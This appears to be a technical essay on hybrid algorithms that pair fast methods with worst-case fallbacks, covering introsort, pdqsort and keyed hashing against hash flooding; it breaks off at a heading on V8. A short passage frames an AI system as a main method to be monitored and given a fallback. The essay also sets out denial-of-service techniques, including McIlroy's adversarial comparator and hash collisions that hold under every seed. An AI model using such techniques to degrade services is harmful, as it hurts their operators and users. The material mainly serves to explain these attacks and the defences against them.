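# Engineering designs that pair fast typical-case methods with worst-case fallbacks

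## What a worst case is, and the parts of a hybrid design

A hybrid design combines a method that works well on typical inputs with a mechanism that limits how badly the system performs on the others. Engineers have built such systems for sorting, hash tables, logic solvers and flight control, mostly because the method they prefer is fast or capable nearly all the time but otherwise has a poor guarantee or none. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have proposed similar designs.

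Linear programming, the problem of optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, for a while forced a choice between speed in practice and a good guarantee on every input. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) recounts that Dantzig's simplex method dates from the 1940s and routinely solves problems with millions of variables. In 1972, Klee and Minty constructed contrived problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ellipsoid method was the first with a good guarantee on every input, but it is too slow in practice to replace simplex. Interior-point methods, which came five years after the ellipsoid method, offered both speed and a guarantee. A hybrid is unnecessary when a single method offers both, but for many problems no method with a good worst-case guarantee is known, or the known ones are too slow to use.

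### Worst case, typical case, adversary

T(X) is the number of steps a method takes on input X. The method's worst case at size N is the largest T(X) over all allowed inputs of that size. "Typical case" is a looser term, meaning either the inputs that occur in practice or an average over some stated distribution of inputs.

The most important property of a worst-case running time is usually how fast it grows with N. Merge sort takes on the order of N log N steps however the list is arranged, where log N is the base-2 logarithm, roughly the number of times N can be halved before reaching 1. Insertion sort takes about N steps on a list that is already sorted and on the order of N² in general. The difference between N log N and N² seems harmless on short lists.

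| Items (N) | N log N steps | N² steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.00001 s against 0.001 s |
| 1 million | 20 million | 1 trillion | 0.02 s against 17 minutes |
| 1 billion | 30 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 s against 32 years |

Constant factors hardly matter beside the difference in growth rate. At a million items, a method that takes five times N log N steps still takes far fewer than one that takes N² steps.

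A worst case is the worst over some set of inputs, and that set deserves as much attention as the bound. Take a cache, a small fast memory that holds k pages of data and must evict one whenever a new page comes in. Roughgarden notes that for every deterministic eviction rule, some sequence of requests makes the cache miss every time, though a rule with perfect foresight would miss at most one request in k. This guarantee is equally poor for good rules and bad ones. Albers and colleagues, whose theorem Roughgarden presents, narrowed the set of inputs. Because real programs tend to request the same pages again soon, they assumed that any run of w consecutive requests touches at most about √w different pages. Under that assumption, the common rule of evicting the least recently used page misses at most 1% of requests with a cache of 10,000 pages. The rule is the same, but the guarantee is far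 better because it covers fewer inputs, and it does not apply to programs that violate the assumption.

An adversary is anyone or anything that selects inputs to make a method fail. Theorists often use the word for an imaginary figure. Karp (1991), in *An introduction to randomized algorithms*, describes a two-player game in which one player picks the algorithm, the other picks the input, and the second player's winnings are the running time. Roughgarden, in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, calls this the "Murphy's Law" model of data and finds it rather paranoid outside security applications. In security applications, the model is accurate because an attacker who can read the source code can look for its worst input.

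Bad inputs can also occur without an adversary. The C++ standard long allowed a few library routines to take quadratic time in the worst case. *Generic Algorithms* explains that the standard did so because the permitted methods were much faster on average and programmers rarely met the bad cases. The second reason depends on which inputs occur in practice, which is hard to check.

### Two meanings of "average"

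An average over inputs weights each T(X) by the probability that X occurs. Erickson (2016), in *Randomized Algorithms*, objects that we rarely know those probabilities, and that assuming every input is equally likely describes real data poorly. The average can also change greatly with the distribution chosen. Musser, in *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, points out that quicksort, the usual fast sorting method, takes N log N time on average if all orderings are equally likely. Some authors prefer a distribution that gives more weight to orderings a short program could generate, arguing that real data has structure. Under that distribution, quicksort takes N² time on average, the same as in its worst case.

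Assuming a distribution can also lead to methods that exploit it. Roughgarden's example is the search for a large clique, a set of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair of points is linked, and a clique of k points is then planted in the network. If k is large enough (some constant times √(n log n), for n points), the trivial method of returning the k points with the most links finds the clique almost every time. The method may be worthless on networks that arose in another way, and one couldn't tell this from its excellent average performance.

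The other kind of average is taken over the method's own random choices, with the input fixed. Erickson illustrates it with a pile of n nuts, exactly one of which fits a given bolt. The only available test is to try a nut on the bolt. A searcher who tries the nuts in a fixed order needs n − 1 tests at worst, and an adversary who knows the order can always force that many by placing the right nut last. A searcher who picks each next nut at random needs (n + 1)/2 − 1/n tests in expectation, wherever the right nut lies. For 100 nuts, the fixed order takes 99 tests at worst, while the random order takes about 50.5 in expectation.

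The fixed-order search also averages about 50.5 tests if the right nut is equally likely to be in any position. When the searcher shuffles the nuts first, that average holds for every arrangement fixed in advance. Computer scientists call the shuffled search's average its worst-case expected cost, which is the largest expected cost on any input, with the expectation taken over the method's own random choices.

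In Karp's game, randomizing amounts to playing a mixed strategy, so the adversary has to choose an input without knowing which of many deterministic methods will process it. The guarantee on expected running time depends on this. The lecture slides *Hashing Functions* state that the adversary may know the algorithm but not the random choices it makes. If those choices leak, or if the adversary can watch the system and adjust its inputs, the guarantee no longer applies because the input was not fixed in advance. Even when the guarantee applies, a single run can take much longer than expected. Musser notes that quicksort with random choices can still take N² steps, although the probability is extremely low.

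### The four parts and the general bound

The following sections mostly cover hybrids that switch from one component to another. These hybrids have four parts. The main method is fast or capable and handles the typical case, but it lacks an acceptable worst-case guarantee. A monitor measures whether the main method is failing or about to fail. The switch rule defines which monitor readings make the fallback take over. The fallback is slower or less capable than the main method but has a known guarantee. In introsort, Musser's sorting routine, the four parts are quicksort, a counter, a limit on the counter, and heapsort, which is slower than quicksort in the typical case.

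Call B the most that the main method can spend before the switch rule fires, including the cost of running the monitor. Call S the cost of switching and F the fallback's worst-case cost. Then on every allowed input

total cost ≤ B + S + F.

The proof has two cases. If the main method finishes before the switch rule fires, it takes time at most B. Otherwise, the total time is the sum of the times for the attempt, the handover and the fallback. Musser's proof for introsort has this form. He bounds the time quicksort can use before it reaches the limit and the time of all the heapsort calls, then adds the two bounds.

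An example with invented figures illustrates why the trade is attractive. Suppose that sorting a million items takes the main method 20 million steps on a typical input and a trillion on its worst, while the fallback never needs more than 80 million. If the hybrid switches to the fallback after 40 million steps, and the switch itself adds a negligible number, it never exceeds 120 million steps. That is 50% more than the fallback's worst case, but roughly 8,000 times fewer than the main method's. If one input in a thousand triggers the switch and takes the full 120 million steps, the average rises by about 0.5%.

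The inequality is almost trivial, but making its three terms true is hard. For B to be a real limit, the switch has to be able to interrupt the main method, and the monitor has to measure something that tracks the main method's failure. Designers often can't measure the quantity they most want. Antipov and Doerr (2026), in *When Switching Algorithms Helps*, study a search for the best string of n bits that starts with a simple evolutionary algorithm (one that makes random changes and keeps those that don't hurt) and moves to a more elaborate one near the end. Their idealized switch rule uses the distance to the optimum, which is unknown in a real search. Their realistic rule switches once the simple algorithm needs more evaluations to make progress than a single round of the elaborate one would take. They prove that both versions need on the order of n log log n evaluations in expectation,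 fewer than either algorithm needs alone. The aim there is speed, not protection, but the result also suggests why a crude monitor can be good enough, since switching works well over a wide range of distances. Antipov and Doerr add that their field largely lacks theory-based guidelines for when and how to switch between algorithms.

F is easy to misjudge because the fallback runs on the inputs that the main method handled badly, not on typical ones. Those inputs may be hard for the fallback too, or may come from an adversary. The fallback's bound therefore has to hold on them, and a guarantee that is only an average over ordinary inputs may protect very little.

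S is close to zero in sorting, since heapsort can start from whatever arrangement quicksort leaves behind, but it can be large elsewhere. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) shows how to combine several online algorithms, which have to act before they know the rest of the input. The scheme cycles through them, switching each time the running cost has grown by a fixed factor. Its guarantee requires that all the algorithms start in the same state, that the system can simulate them simultaneously, and that the cost of moving from one algorithm's state to another's is bounded. Without that last condition, a single switch could add more cost than the failure it was meant to cut short.

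### Other ways to limit the loss

A design can also randomize its method, as in the search for the nut, instead of switching to a fallback. There is then nothing to monitor, and an adversary can't deliberately trigger the worst case.

A system can also stop and take a safe default, an action chosen in advance to do little harm if it is wrong and used when no answer arrives in time. A railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks works this way. It will sometimes stop a train needlessly, which is acceptable if such stops are rare and cause little disruption. The default leaves the original problem unsolved, so its suitability depends on how much harm that does.

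The remaining option is to run several methods at once and accept whichever finishes first. Karp describes a test for prime numbers that alternates between two procedures, one that can only prove a number is composite and one that can only prove it is prime, so neither is sure to give an answer by itself. For any number, one of the two will eventually produce a proof with probability 1, and nobody has to guess beforehand which one.

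A hybrid's overhead depends heavily on whether its methods can keep their partial work. In *Optimal Constructions of Hybrid Algorithms*, Kao, Ma and colleagues consider w methods, only one of which succeeds in the worst case. With enough memory to keep all of them in progress, running them side by side takes w times as long as running the successful method alone, and no strategy does better in the worst case. With room for only one, the system must abandon a method before it tries another. Kao and colleagues model this as a robot searching w paths from a common starting point, and they count the walk back as well as the walk out. The best deterministic strategy then travels up to 1 + 2wʷ/(w − 1)ʷ⁻¹ times as far as going straight to the goal. For two methods the factor is 9, compared with 2 when both can be kept in progress. Part of the reason these factors are so large is that the strategies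 have no fallback with a known running time.

### Lost time and lasting harm

So far we have counted only steps, and a wasted step loses only time. After a failed attempt at sorting, the list still holds the same items, so the fallback can do its whole job a little late. The bound B + S + F depends on this, because it includes a failure only as added time.

Some failures do harm that no later component can undo. An aircraft controller that fails for two seconds close to the ground may leave the aircraft in a state from which even the best backup pilot could not recover, and then F has no finite value. B also changes meaning and becomes the damage done before the switch, which is at most the number of actions the main method takes before the monitor trips, multiplied by the most harm one action can do. A designer can lower this bound by making the monitor trip sooner. But if a single action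 can do unlimited harm, a monitor that reports failures only after they happen gives no bound, and the system has to switch earlier, on a warning, while the fallback can still keep it safe.

For introsort, keyed hashing and solver timeouts, the worst case is mainly lost time, which is a large part of why their guarantees are so clean. For physical systems with backup controllers, it can be irreversible harm, which is also the main worry in alignment. An AI system that behaves well on the inputs its developers have tried is a main method in the sense defined above, because it is capable but has no worst-case guarantee. When does pairing such a method with a fallback guarantee anything, and would the conditions that make the pairing work for a sorting routine hold for the AI system?

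## Introsort: counting recursion depth and switching to heapsort

Musser published introsort in 1997 to give software libraries a sorting routine that is as fast as quicksort on most inputs but never takes quadratic time.

### Quicksort and its bad inputs

Quicksort picks one item of the list as a pivot and moves the smaller items in front of it and the larger ones behind it. It repeats this on each part until the parts are very small. Each partition compares every other item with the pivot once, so partitioning n items takes about n comparisons. If every pivot lands near the middle, about log₂ N levels of halving reduce a list of N items to single items. The parts at each level hold at most N items in total, so the sort takes about N log₂ N comparisons. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each partition removes only one item, and the comparisons add up to (N − 1) + (N − 2) + … + 1,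 or about N²/2.

The choice of pivot therefore decides the running time. Always taking the first item makes a sorted list a worst case, which is a problem because programs often sort lists that are nearly in order. A common remedy is the median of three, which uses whichever of the first, middle and last items has a value between the other two. On a sorted list, this picks the middle item.

The median of three has bad inputs of its own, which Musser calls "median-of-3 killers". With eight items, his construction gives

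1 5 3 7 2 4 6 8

The first, middle (here the fifth) and last items are 1, 2 and 8, so the pivot is 2, the second-smallest item. Partitioning swaps the 5 and the 2 and splits off only two items, leaving 3 7 5 4 6 8. The candidates are now 3, 4 and 8, so the pivot is 4, again the second smallest. On a killer sequence of length N (a multiple of 4), this happens N/4 times while the remaining part shrinks from N items to N/2. Those partitions alone take about 3N²/16 comparisons, which is 768 million for 64,000 items, and Musser counted 770 million.

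*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) shows how to produce such inputs without knowing how a particular quicksort picks its pivots. The C library's sorting function compares items only by calling a function that the user supplies, and McIlroy supplied one that makes up the values while the sort is running. Every item starts as "gas", meaning that its value is undecided but larger than any value decided so far. When the sort compares two gas items, the function freezes one of them at the next value in the series 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two frozen items compare by their values.

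The comparison function freezes the pivot early, fixing its value while most other items are still gas (not yet assigned a value). The pivot takes part in every comparison during partitioning, so the function treats the gas item that most recently survived a comparison as the likely pivot and freezes it first. Every remaining gas item is then larger than the pivot, and almost the whole list lands on one side. The comparison results are all consistent with one ordering, so the sort cannot detect the manipulation. The finished array is an ordinary list that will make the same deterministic quicksort take quadratic time again.

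McIlroy's program forced about 0.25n² comparisons from a median-of-three quicksort and about 0.088n² from a version that samples more items before choosing a pivot. The extra sampling lowered the constant, but the growth was still quadratic. Random pivots don't help either, because the program sets the values after the sort has picked the pivot. (A list saved from one such run would be harmless on the next, when the random choices differ.) Notes in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program that uses McIlroy's method, list 8,388,649 comparisons for quicksort with random pivots on 4,096 items, 48,233 for heapsort and 151,580 for introsort.

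### The algorithm line by line

In outline, introsort runs as follows.

```
sort(list of N items):
    loop(list, limit = 2 × floor(log2 N))
    insertion_sort(list)

loop(part, limit):
    while part has more than 16 items:
        if limit = 0:
            heapsort(part)
            return
        limit = limit − 1
        split part at a median-of-three pivot
        loop(right side, limit)
        part = left side
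```

The outer routine sets the depth limit, which is 40 for about a million items. The inner routine leaves parts of 16 items or fewer alone. For a larger part, it checks the limit, lowers it by one and partitions. It then calls itself on the right side and loops to process the left. Each call has its own copy of the limit, so both sides of a split start with the same remaining depth, and bad pivots on one side don't reduce the depth available to the other.

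A part whose depth limit reaches zero has been through 2 log₂ N partitions and still has more than 16 items. Equal splits would have reduced it to 16 or fewer in about half as many partitions. Introsort then switches to heapsort for that part only. When the loop ends, each small part contains the right items but they may be out of order, so one pass of insertion sort puts them in place. Insertion sort takes quadratic time in general, but here no item has to move more than 15 positions, so the pass takes at most a fixed number of steps per item.

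Heapsort arranges its items as a heap, a tree stored in the array, with no item larger than its parent, so the largest item is at the top. It swaps that item with the last one, shrinks the heap by one, and moves the new top item down by repeatedly swapping it with its larger child until neither child is larger. A heap of n items has about log₂ n levels, and each step down takes two comparisons, so n removals take at most about 2n log₂ n comparisons. Building the heap adds at most a constant multiple of n comparisons. These limits hold for any initial order of the items.

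### The N log N bound

Parts of the array at the same recursion depth never overlap, so partitioning all of them takes at most about N comparisons. Introsort limits the depth to 2 log₂ N, so all the partitioning together takes at most about 2N log₂ N comparisons.

Suppose heapsort runs on parts of n₁, n₂, …, nⱼ items. These don't overlap either, because introsort never splits a part that it has given to heapsort, so their sizes add up to at most N. If heapsort needs at most c·n log₂ n comparisons for n items, then all the calls together cost

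Σ c·nᵢ log₂ nᵢ ≤ c log₂ N · Σ nᵢ ≤ c·N log₂ N.

Introsort therefore takes at most about (2 + c)·N log₂ N comparisons on any list, plus a multiple of N for the final insertion pass. The proof uses only the facts that the depth limit is a constant times log N and that the fallback has an N log N worst case, so any other sort with that worst case could replace heapsort.

For N = 2²⁰, a little over a million elements, introsort's depth limit is 40, so partitioning takes at most about 40N comparisons. Heapsort takes at most about 2N × 20, or another 40N, which brings the total to roughly 8 × 10⁷. Without the switch to heapsort, McIlroy's adversary forces N²/4 comparisons, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹. At a billion comparisons a second, sorting would take at most about a tenth of a second with the switch and about four and a half minutes without it. Musser counted about 25 million comparisons for introsort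 on random lists of nearly this size, so the upper bound is only three to four times the typical number.

### Why heapsort is only the fallback

Heapsort is safe on every input, but Musser's measurements show why introsort doesn't use it from the start. He counted comparisons, assignments, and the operations that step through the list and calculate positions in it. The totals for 64,000 items were as follows.

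| Input | Introsort | Quicksort | Heapsort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7.4 million | 7.4 million | 31.4 million |
| Median-of-three killer | 38.0 million | 2,312 million | 31.5 million |

On random lists, introsort does the same amount of work as quicksort, and heapsort does over four times as much. Heapsort makes about 15% fewer comparisons than quicksort but does far more arithmetic on positions. Musser found that it ran two to five times slower than quicksort on most inputs. On a killer sequence of 100,000 items, introsort took 0.83 seconds on his 70 MHz workstation, and the library's quicksort took 172 seconds.

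The bottom row also shows that introsort needs about 20% more operations than heapsort alone on killer sequences, because it partitions many times before switching to heapsort. This overhead is small, and such sequences hardly ever occur.

Introsort can also switch to heapsort unnecessarily. Musser built "two-faced" sequences that produce bad partitions up to the depth limit and are random after that. On these inputs, introsort switches at the point where quicksort would have recovered, so it finishes later than plain quicksort. The slowdown is limited to the usual difference in speed between heapsort and quicksort.

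A lower depth limit would trigger the switch to heapsort more often, and a higher one would waste more partitions before the switch. Musser chose the factor of 2 because it worked well in trials. In 2017, a contributor to the LLVM compiler project tried limits from log₂ N to 4 log₂ N and also got good performance around 2 log₂ N.

*Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, an account of replacing the sorting routine across Google's C++ code, reports that the fallback runs in only one in several thousand production calls and that adding it brought no statistically significant speed-up. Quicksort already performed well on real data, and the main gain was protection against lists deliberately constructed to make it slow.

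### Seven years without a depth limit

That may explain why libc++, LLVM's version of the C++ standard library, went so long without the switch to heapsort. The C++ standard at first required its sort function to take N log N comparisons on average. The 2011 edition made this a worst-case requirement, partly because of McIlroy's adversary. In September 2014 Orson Peters ran the adversary against libc++ and filed the results with LLVM as *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case, standard mandates O(N log(N))*. To sort 6,400 items, libc++ made 5,264,298 comparisons, while the GNU library, which already used introsort, made 244,850.

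Peters attached a patch. A maintainer first wanted benchmarks to make sure the change wouldn't slow down ordinary sorting, and LLVM didn't adopt introsort until November 2021. The commit, *Add introsort to avoid O(n^2) behavior*, includes timings on adversarial lists of 32-bit integers.

| Items | Before, ns per item | After, ns per item |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.45 | 3.00 |
| 64 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| 256 | 132 | 69.0 |
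| 1,024 | 498 | 118 |
| 262,144 | 61,431 | 210 |

For the longest list, the total time fell from about 16 seconds to about 0.055 seconds. Lists of 64 items or fewer took longer, by roughly a third at 64 items.

Adding introsort also made programs larger, which step counts don't measure. A C++ compiler generates a separate copy of the sorting routine for many of the types and comparison functions that a program uses, so any code added to the routine is repeated many times. Zhao (2022), in *Add introsort to avoid O(n^2) behavior*, traced an increase of about 120 KB in Chrome's Android package to this change. In the same review thread, Meenai (2022) reported large increases in Meta's Android apps, and Grieve (2022) put sorting code at more than 1% of Chrome's binary on 32-bit ARM phones. Every user of those apps downloads the fallback, though very few will ever sort a list that needs it. Musser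 had foreseen the problem in 1997, when he estimated that introsort needs about twice as much code as quicksort or heapsort alone.

### A depth limit that failed to count

The bound also depends on the code counting every level. In STDCXX-397, a bug report against Apache's C++ standard library, Joshua Lehrer described an introsort that missed some. It halved its limit instead of subtracting one, and switched to heapsort when the limit reached zero. The loop header halved the limit before each new pass over a left side, but the recursive call on the right side came earlier in the loop and received the old value.

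If bad pivots keep leaving most of the items on the right, the limit never falls along that chain of calls and heapsort never starts. Musser's killer sequences have this effect because each partition leaves only two items on the left. The same fault removes the cap on recursion depth and therefore on stack memory. Lehrer's fix moved the halving to just before the recursive call.

The faulty routine sorts every list correctly and runs at normal speed on typical ones, so a test that checks only whether the output is in order would never catch this bug. Finding it requires running the routine on a bad input and counting the steps. Apache linked the report to another open issue, a complaint that the library's complexity tests were not strict enough.

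### Introselect

A related problem is to find the i-th smallest item without sorting everything. Hoare's selection algorithm partitions as quicksort does but continues only into the part that contains the wanted item. With even splits, the total work is N + N/2 + N/4 + …, or about 2N. The killer sequences make its running time quadratic as well.

Musser's introselect, the selection counterpart of introsort, switches to a slower algorithm with a linear worst case if any k consecutive partitions, for some fixed k, fail to cut the remaining part at least in half. Partitioning therefore takes at most k(N + N/2 + N/4 + …), or about 2kN, steps, and the whole search stays linear. Introsort's depth limit would guarantee only N log N time for selection, and a limit that doesn't grow with N would trigger the switch on most long lists.

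Library authors have been slower to adopt this. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* found that LLVM's selection routine still took quadratic time on adversarial inputs. GNU's switched to a heap-based method, which guarantees only N log N time. The C++ standard permits both because it still specifies only average complexity for selection.

### Counting bad partitions

Introsort counts both good and bad partitions toward its depth limit. *Pattern-defeating Quicksort* (Peters, 2021) reports that, in tests for a successor to introsort, sorts of patterned data often started badly and then recovered once a few partitions had broken up the pattern. By then, introsort may have used so much of its limit that it still switches to heapsort.

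Pattern-defeating quicksort, or pdqsort, counts only bad partitions, which Peters defines as those leaving less than one eighth of the items on one side. Its counter starts at log₂ N and falls by one at each bad partition along a branch. When the counter reaches zero, pdqsort switches to heapsort. Any branch therefore has at most log₂ N levels of bad partitions, and each level takes at most about N steps. A good partition leaves at most seven eighths of the items on either side, so the number of good levels is also at most a constant times log N. Including heapsort, the total running time is again at most proportional to N log N.

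The threshold of one eighth is based on the fallback's speed. Peters measured heapsort at about half the speed of quicksort on shuffled data. A quicksort whose every split was 80/20 would run only about 40% slower than one with perfect splits, but with splits of one eighth to seven eighths it would take about 1.8 times as long. When splits are more uneven than that, heapsort starts to be the better choice. A different fallback or processor would need a different threshold.

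After a bad partition, pdqsort also swaps a few items so that it picks later pivots from different candidates. This breaks many patterns without using random numbers, so the sort remains deterministic. An attacker can still force it to switch to heapsort, but the running time stays within O(n log n).

*CAFS* (2026), which proposes a sort for integers with many repeated values, reports that pdqsort runs at 1.5 to 3 times the speed of introsort on random input. The gain comes from a partitioning method that avoids mispredicted branches in the processor, not from the fallback. By 2021, Rust's standard library had adopted pdqsort for its unstable sort, which may reorder equal items. In C++, introsort is still the standard choice in 2026, and LLVM's libc++ sets the recursion depth limit at twice the logarithm of the list's length.

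### Machine-checked proofs

In *Efficient Verified Implementation of Introsort and Pdqsort*, Lammich used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify implementations of both algorithms that closely follow the GNU and Boost libraries. The proof shows that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. It covers the program down to the low-level code that the LLVM compiler processes, and the verified versions ran about as fast as the originals.

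This theorem doesn't cover running time. Lammich's proof of correctness holds for any value of the depth counter, because both branches sort. An introsort with Apache's fault could therefore satisfy the same theorem and still take quadratic time. Later verification work added a machine-checked N log N bound for an implementation of introsort that is also about as fast as the GNU version. A hybrid needs both proofs, because correct components don't guarantee that the switch happens in time.

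### Why the switch works

Introsort monitors quicksort with a single counter that tracks recursion depth. Partitioning takes at most N comparisons per level, so limiting the number of levels bounds the total number of comparisons. The program doesn't have to estimate whether quicksort is performing badly, and bad partitioning can't continue past the depth limit. The counter sometimes triggers an unnecessary switch to heapsort, as the two-faced sequences demonstrate, but this only slows the sort.

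Switching to heapsort takes almost no extra work, and every partition that quicksort has completed remains valid. Both methods sort correctly, so the switch can't make the result wrong, and a badly tuned depth limit only makes introsort slower.

The killer sequences that make quicksort take quadratic time aren't hard for heapsort. In Musser's counts, heapsort needed 31.4 million operations on random lists and 31.5 million on killer sequences of the same length. An attacker can force introsort to switch to heapsort, but heapsort's O(n log n) bound holds for every order of the items.

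"Every order" assumes that the comparison function describes a consistent order. C++ makes this a precondition, but programmers violate it fairly often, for example with a function that reports an item as smaller than itself. Google's engineers found that with such a function, libc++'s sort could run normally on 30 items and crash on 31. *Revert the bitset sort optimization* (ldionne, 2023) withdrew a later speed-up from LLVM 16 because it could access memory outside the list when the comparison function was invalid.

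## Keyed hashing: using a secret key so that attackers cannot choose collisions

Hash tables, like quicksort, are fast on nearly every input but take quadratic time on inputs that an attacker can construct. Introsort handles such inputs with a counter and a second algorithm. Most hash tables instead choose where to store data with a function that depends on a secret random number, so the attacker can't tell which inputs will be slow.

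### What a collision costs

A hash table stores each item under a key, such as a user name. A hash function turns the key into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by m, the number of slots in the table, gives the item's slot. (The secret that selects the hash function is also called a key. To keep the two apart, it is always a "secret key" or "seed" here.)

Two keys collide if they land in the same slot. In the common design called chaining, each slot holds a list of its entries, and the program checks a new key against the whole list in case it is already there. If n different keys all land in one slot, the first needs no comparisons, the second needs one, and the last needs n − 1. The total is

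0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2,

or about n²/2. For 100,000 keys, that is 5 billion comparisons. Random keys would practically never do this, since the probability is (1/m)ⁿ⁻¹, but an attacker who knows the hash function can search for colliding keys in advance.

### Universal families

In 1979, Carter and Wegman proposed choosing the hash function at random from a suitable family. As University of Illinois' *Hashing* defines it, a family H is 2-universal if any two distinct keys x and y satisfy

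Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ 1/m,

where the probability is over the random choice of h from H. Nothing in the definition requires the keys themselves to be random.

The expected cost follows in two steps. Inserting n distinct keys into a chained table of fixed size compares each colliding pair exactly once, when the later key of the pair arrives. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each collides with probability at most 1/m, so

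expected comparisons ≤ n(n − 1)/(2m).

Lecture notes from Princeton University derive the same formula for the number of collisions. The formula adds the collision probabilities of all pairs of keys, which is valid whether or not the pairs are independent. With n = 10⁵ keys in m = 2¹⁷ (131,072) slots, the bound is about 3.8 × 10⁴ comparisons, compared with 5 × 10⁹ if all the keys collide. The expected length of the list that holds a given key is at most 1 + (n − 1)/m, or about 1.76 entries.

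Carter and Wegman's original family is simple enough to check by hand. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, describe it as a random constant plus the product of a random vector with the input, modulo a large prime p. If a key consists of the bytes x₁, x₂, …, xᵣ, then

h(x) = (a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aᵣxᵣ) mod p.

Suppose two keys, x and y, differ in their first byte. For any choice of the other multipliers, exactly one value of a₁ makes the two results equal, because x₁ − y₁ has a unique inverse modulo p. The program picks a₁ at random from p values, so the keys collide with probability 1/p. A table with p slots therefore meets the definition.

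This bound on the average still allows an unlucky draw in which all 100,000 keys collide, with probability at most 1 in 131,072. The definition also allows fairly long lists. A list of L entries contains L(L − 1)/2 colliding pairs, so the bound on pairs limits the expected length of the longest list only to about 277.

As with other randomized methods, the bound fails if the random choice leaks. This is a serious risk with Carter and Wegman's formula because it is linear, so anyone who sees enough outputs can solve for the multipliers and then compute collisions.

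### Hash flooding

Hash flooding is an attack that fills a hash table with colliding keys. Crosby and Wallach showed in 2003 that the attacker needs only a known, deterministic hash function, control over the keys, and a way to get enough of them into the table.

Their clearest demonstration used two versions of Perl with different hash functions. About an hour of computing produced some 90,000 short strings designed to collide in each version. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to insert the strings built for it, but under 2 seconds to insert those built for Perl 5.8.0. Perl 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds for its own strings and under 2 seconds for the others. The strings caused the slowdown only when they were built for the hash function in use, which is why keeping the choice of function secret helps.

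Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. On their machine, Bro normally handled about 1,200 connection-opening packets a second, but only 24 a second when the packets' hashes collided. Attack traffic of 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, made it drop up to 71% of the packets it received. An intruder could use this to keep Bro from detecting a second attack.

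They recommended universal hashing and measured its speed. When the data came from main memory, a version tuned for short inputs processed 33 MB a second, while a function that only XORed the input together processed 50 MB a second. (XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.) In preliminary tests on two Perl scripts that did little except use hash tables, a universal function raised or lowered the running time by at most 10%.

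Many developers didn't follow the advice. Klink and zeri's *Effective Denial of Service attacks against web application platforms*, presented at a conference in December 2011, showed that a single web request could occupy a server's processor for minutes to hours. The flaw affected PHP, ASP.NET, Java and other popular platforms, mostly regardless of the application running on them.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Hash table implementations vulnerable to algorithmic complexity attacks* (2011) describes two kinds of response. Ruby randomized its hash function, while Apache Tomcat, a Java web server, limited each request to 10,000 parameters by default, and PHP's developers added a similar setting. Such a limit doesn't make collisions harder to produce, but it restricts how many keys can collide in one request. With 10,000 parameters, a request can cause at most about 50 million comparisons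 in the table that holds them, which a server can handle if such requests are rare. A size limit can also be too high to prevent an attack. Crosby and Wallach cite a report that 400 packets a second could overload a four-processor Linux server through its table of network routes, even though that table had a size limit.

### Collisions that work for every seed

A year later, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (djb), Aumasson and Boßlet showed in their talk *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded* (2012) that several of the randomized functions were still vulnerable. For MurmurHash and Google's CityHash64, they constructed sets of keys that collided under every seed. They demonstrated attacks on a Ruby on Rails application and on the then-current version of Java. They also found that an attacker could easily recover the 128-bit seed of Python's new randomized hash.

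A fast hash function usually reads its input in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. The seed only sets the starting state. Suppose that changing one block alters the state, and a matching change to the next block cancels the alteration. If the cancellation works from any starting state, the original and changed inputs collide under every seed, so choosing the seed at random and keeping it secret does not prevent the collision. In Carter and Wegman's terms, the probability that this pair collides is 1 instead of at most 1/m.

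The same mistake turned up in QUIC, the network protocol that underlies the current version of HTTP. Clients choose their own connection identifiers, and many servers use these as keys in a hash table. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory* reports that about a third of 24 QUIC implementations were vulnerable to hash flooding. In tests on one library, 10,000 malicious connections slowed the server by a factor of 300.

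One of the affected libraries, lsquic, used the seeded hash function XXH32. Bottinelli (2025), in *Cut To The QUIC*, found over 100,000 ways to change any eight-byte input without changing its hash, all of which work for every seed. An experimental Rust implementation was vulnerable because its developers had chosen a different hash table from Rust's standard one, which resists flooding.

### SipHash

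Aumasson and Bernstein, who presented SipHash in the 2012 talk, designed it to meet a stronger goal than universality. It is a pseudorandom function, which means that nobody without the secret key can feasibly tell its outputs from random numbers. Donenfeld adds in *SipHash*, which documents the Linux kernel's version, that this holds even if an attacker sees many outputs. Carter and Wegman's linear formula does not have this property.

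SipHash fills a state of four 64-bit words from a 128-bit secret key and fixed constants. It reads the input eight bytes at a time, XORing each block into the state before and after a few rounds of mixing. Each round uses additions, bit rotations and XORs. After the last block, SipHash runs more rounds and XORs the four words together to give a 64-bit result. Linux uses the "2-4" variant, with two rounds per block and four at the end.

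Even with pseudorandom outputs, an attacker who could see which slot each key lands in could collect colliding keys by trial and error. But with 131,072 slots, only about one key in 131,072 lands in any given slot, so collecting 100,000 keys for the same slot would take about 13 billion trials.

SipHash is designed for short inputs because most keys in hash tables are short. Its designers called it competitive in speed with the weak functions it was meant to replace, and by the end of 2012 Perl 5, Ruby, Rust and OpenDNS had adopted it. For programmers who still find it too slow, Linux offers HalfSipHash, which has fewer rounds, a 64-bit secret key and a 32-bit output. Donenfeld says even this version is roughly three times slower than the older JenkinsHash. He warns that an attacker could easily find the shorter secret key by trying every possibility, and permits HalfSipHash only in hash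 tables whose hash values never leave the kernel.

### Missing seeds in V8

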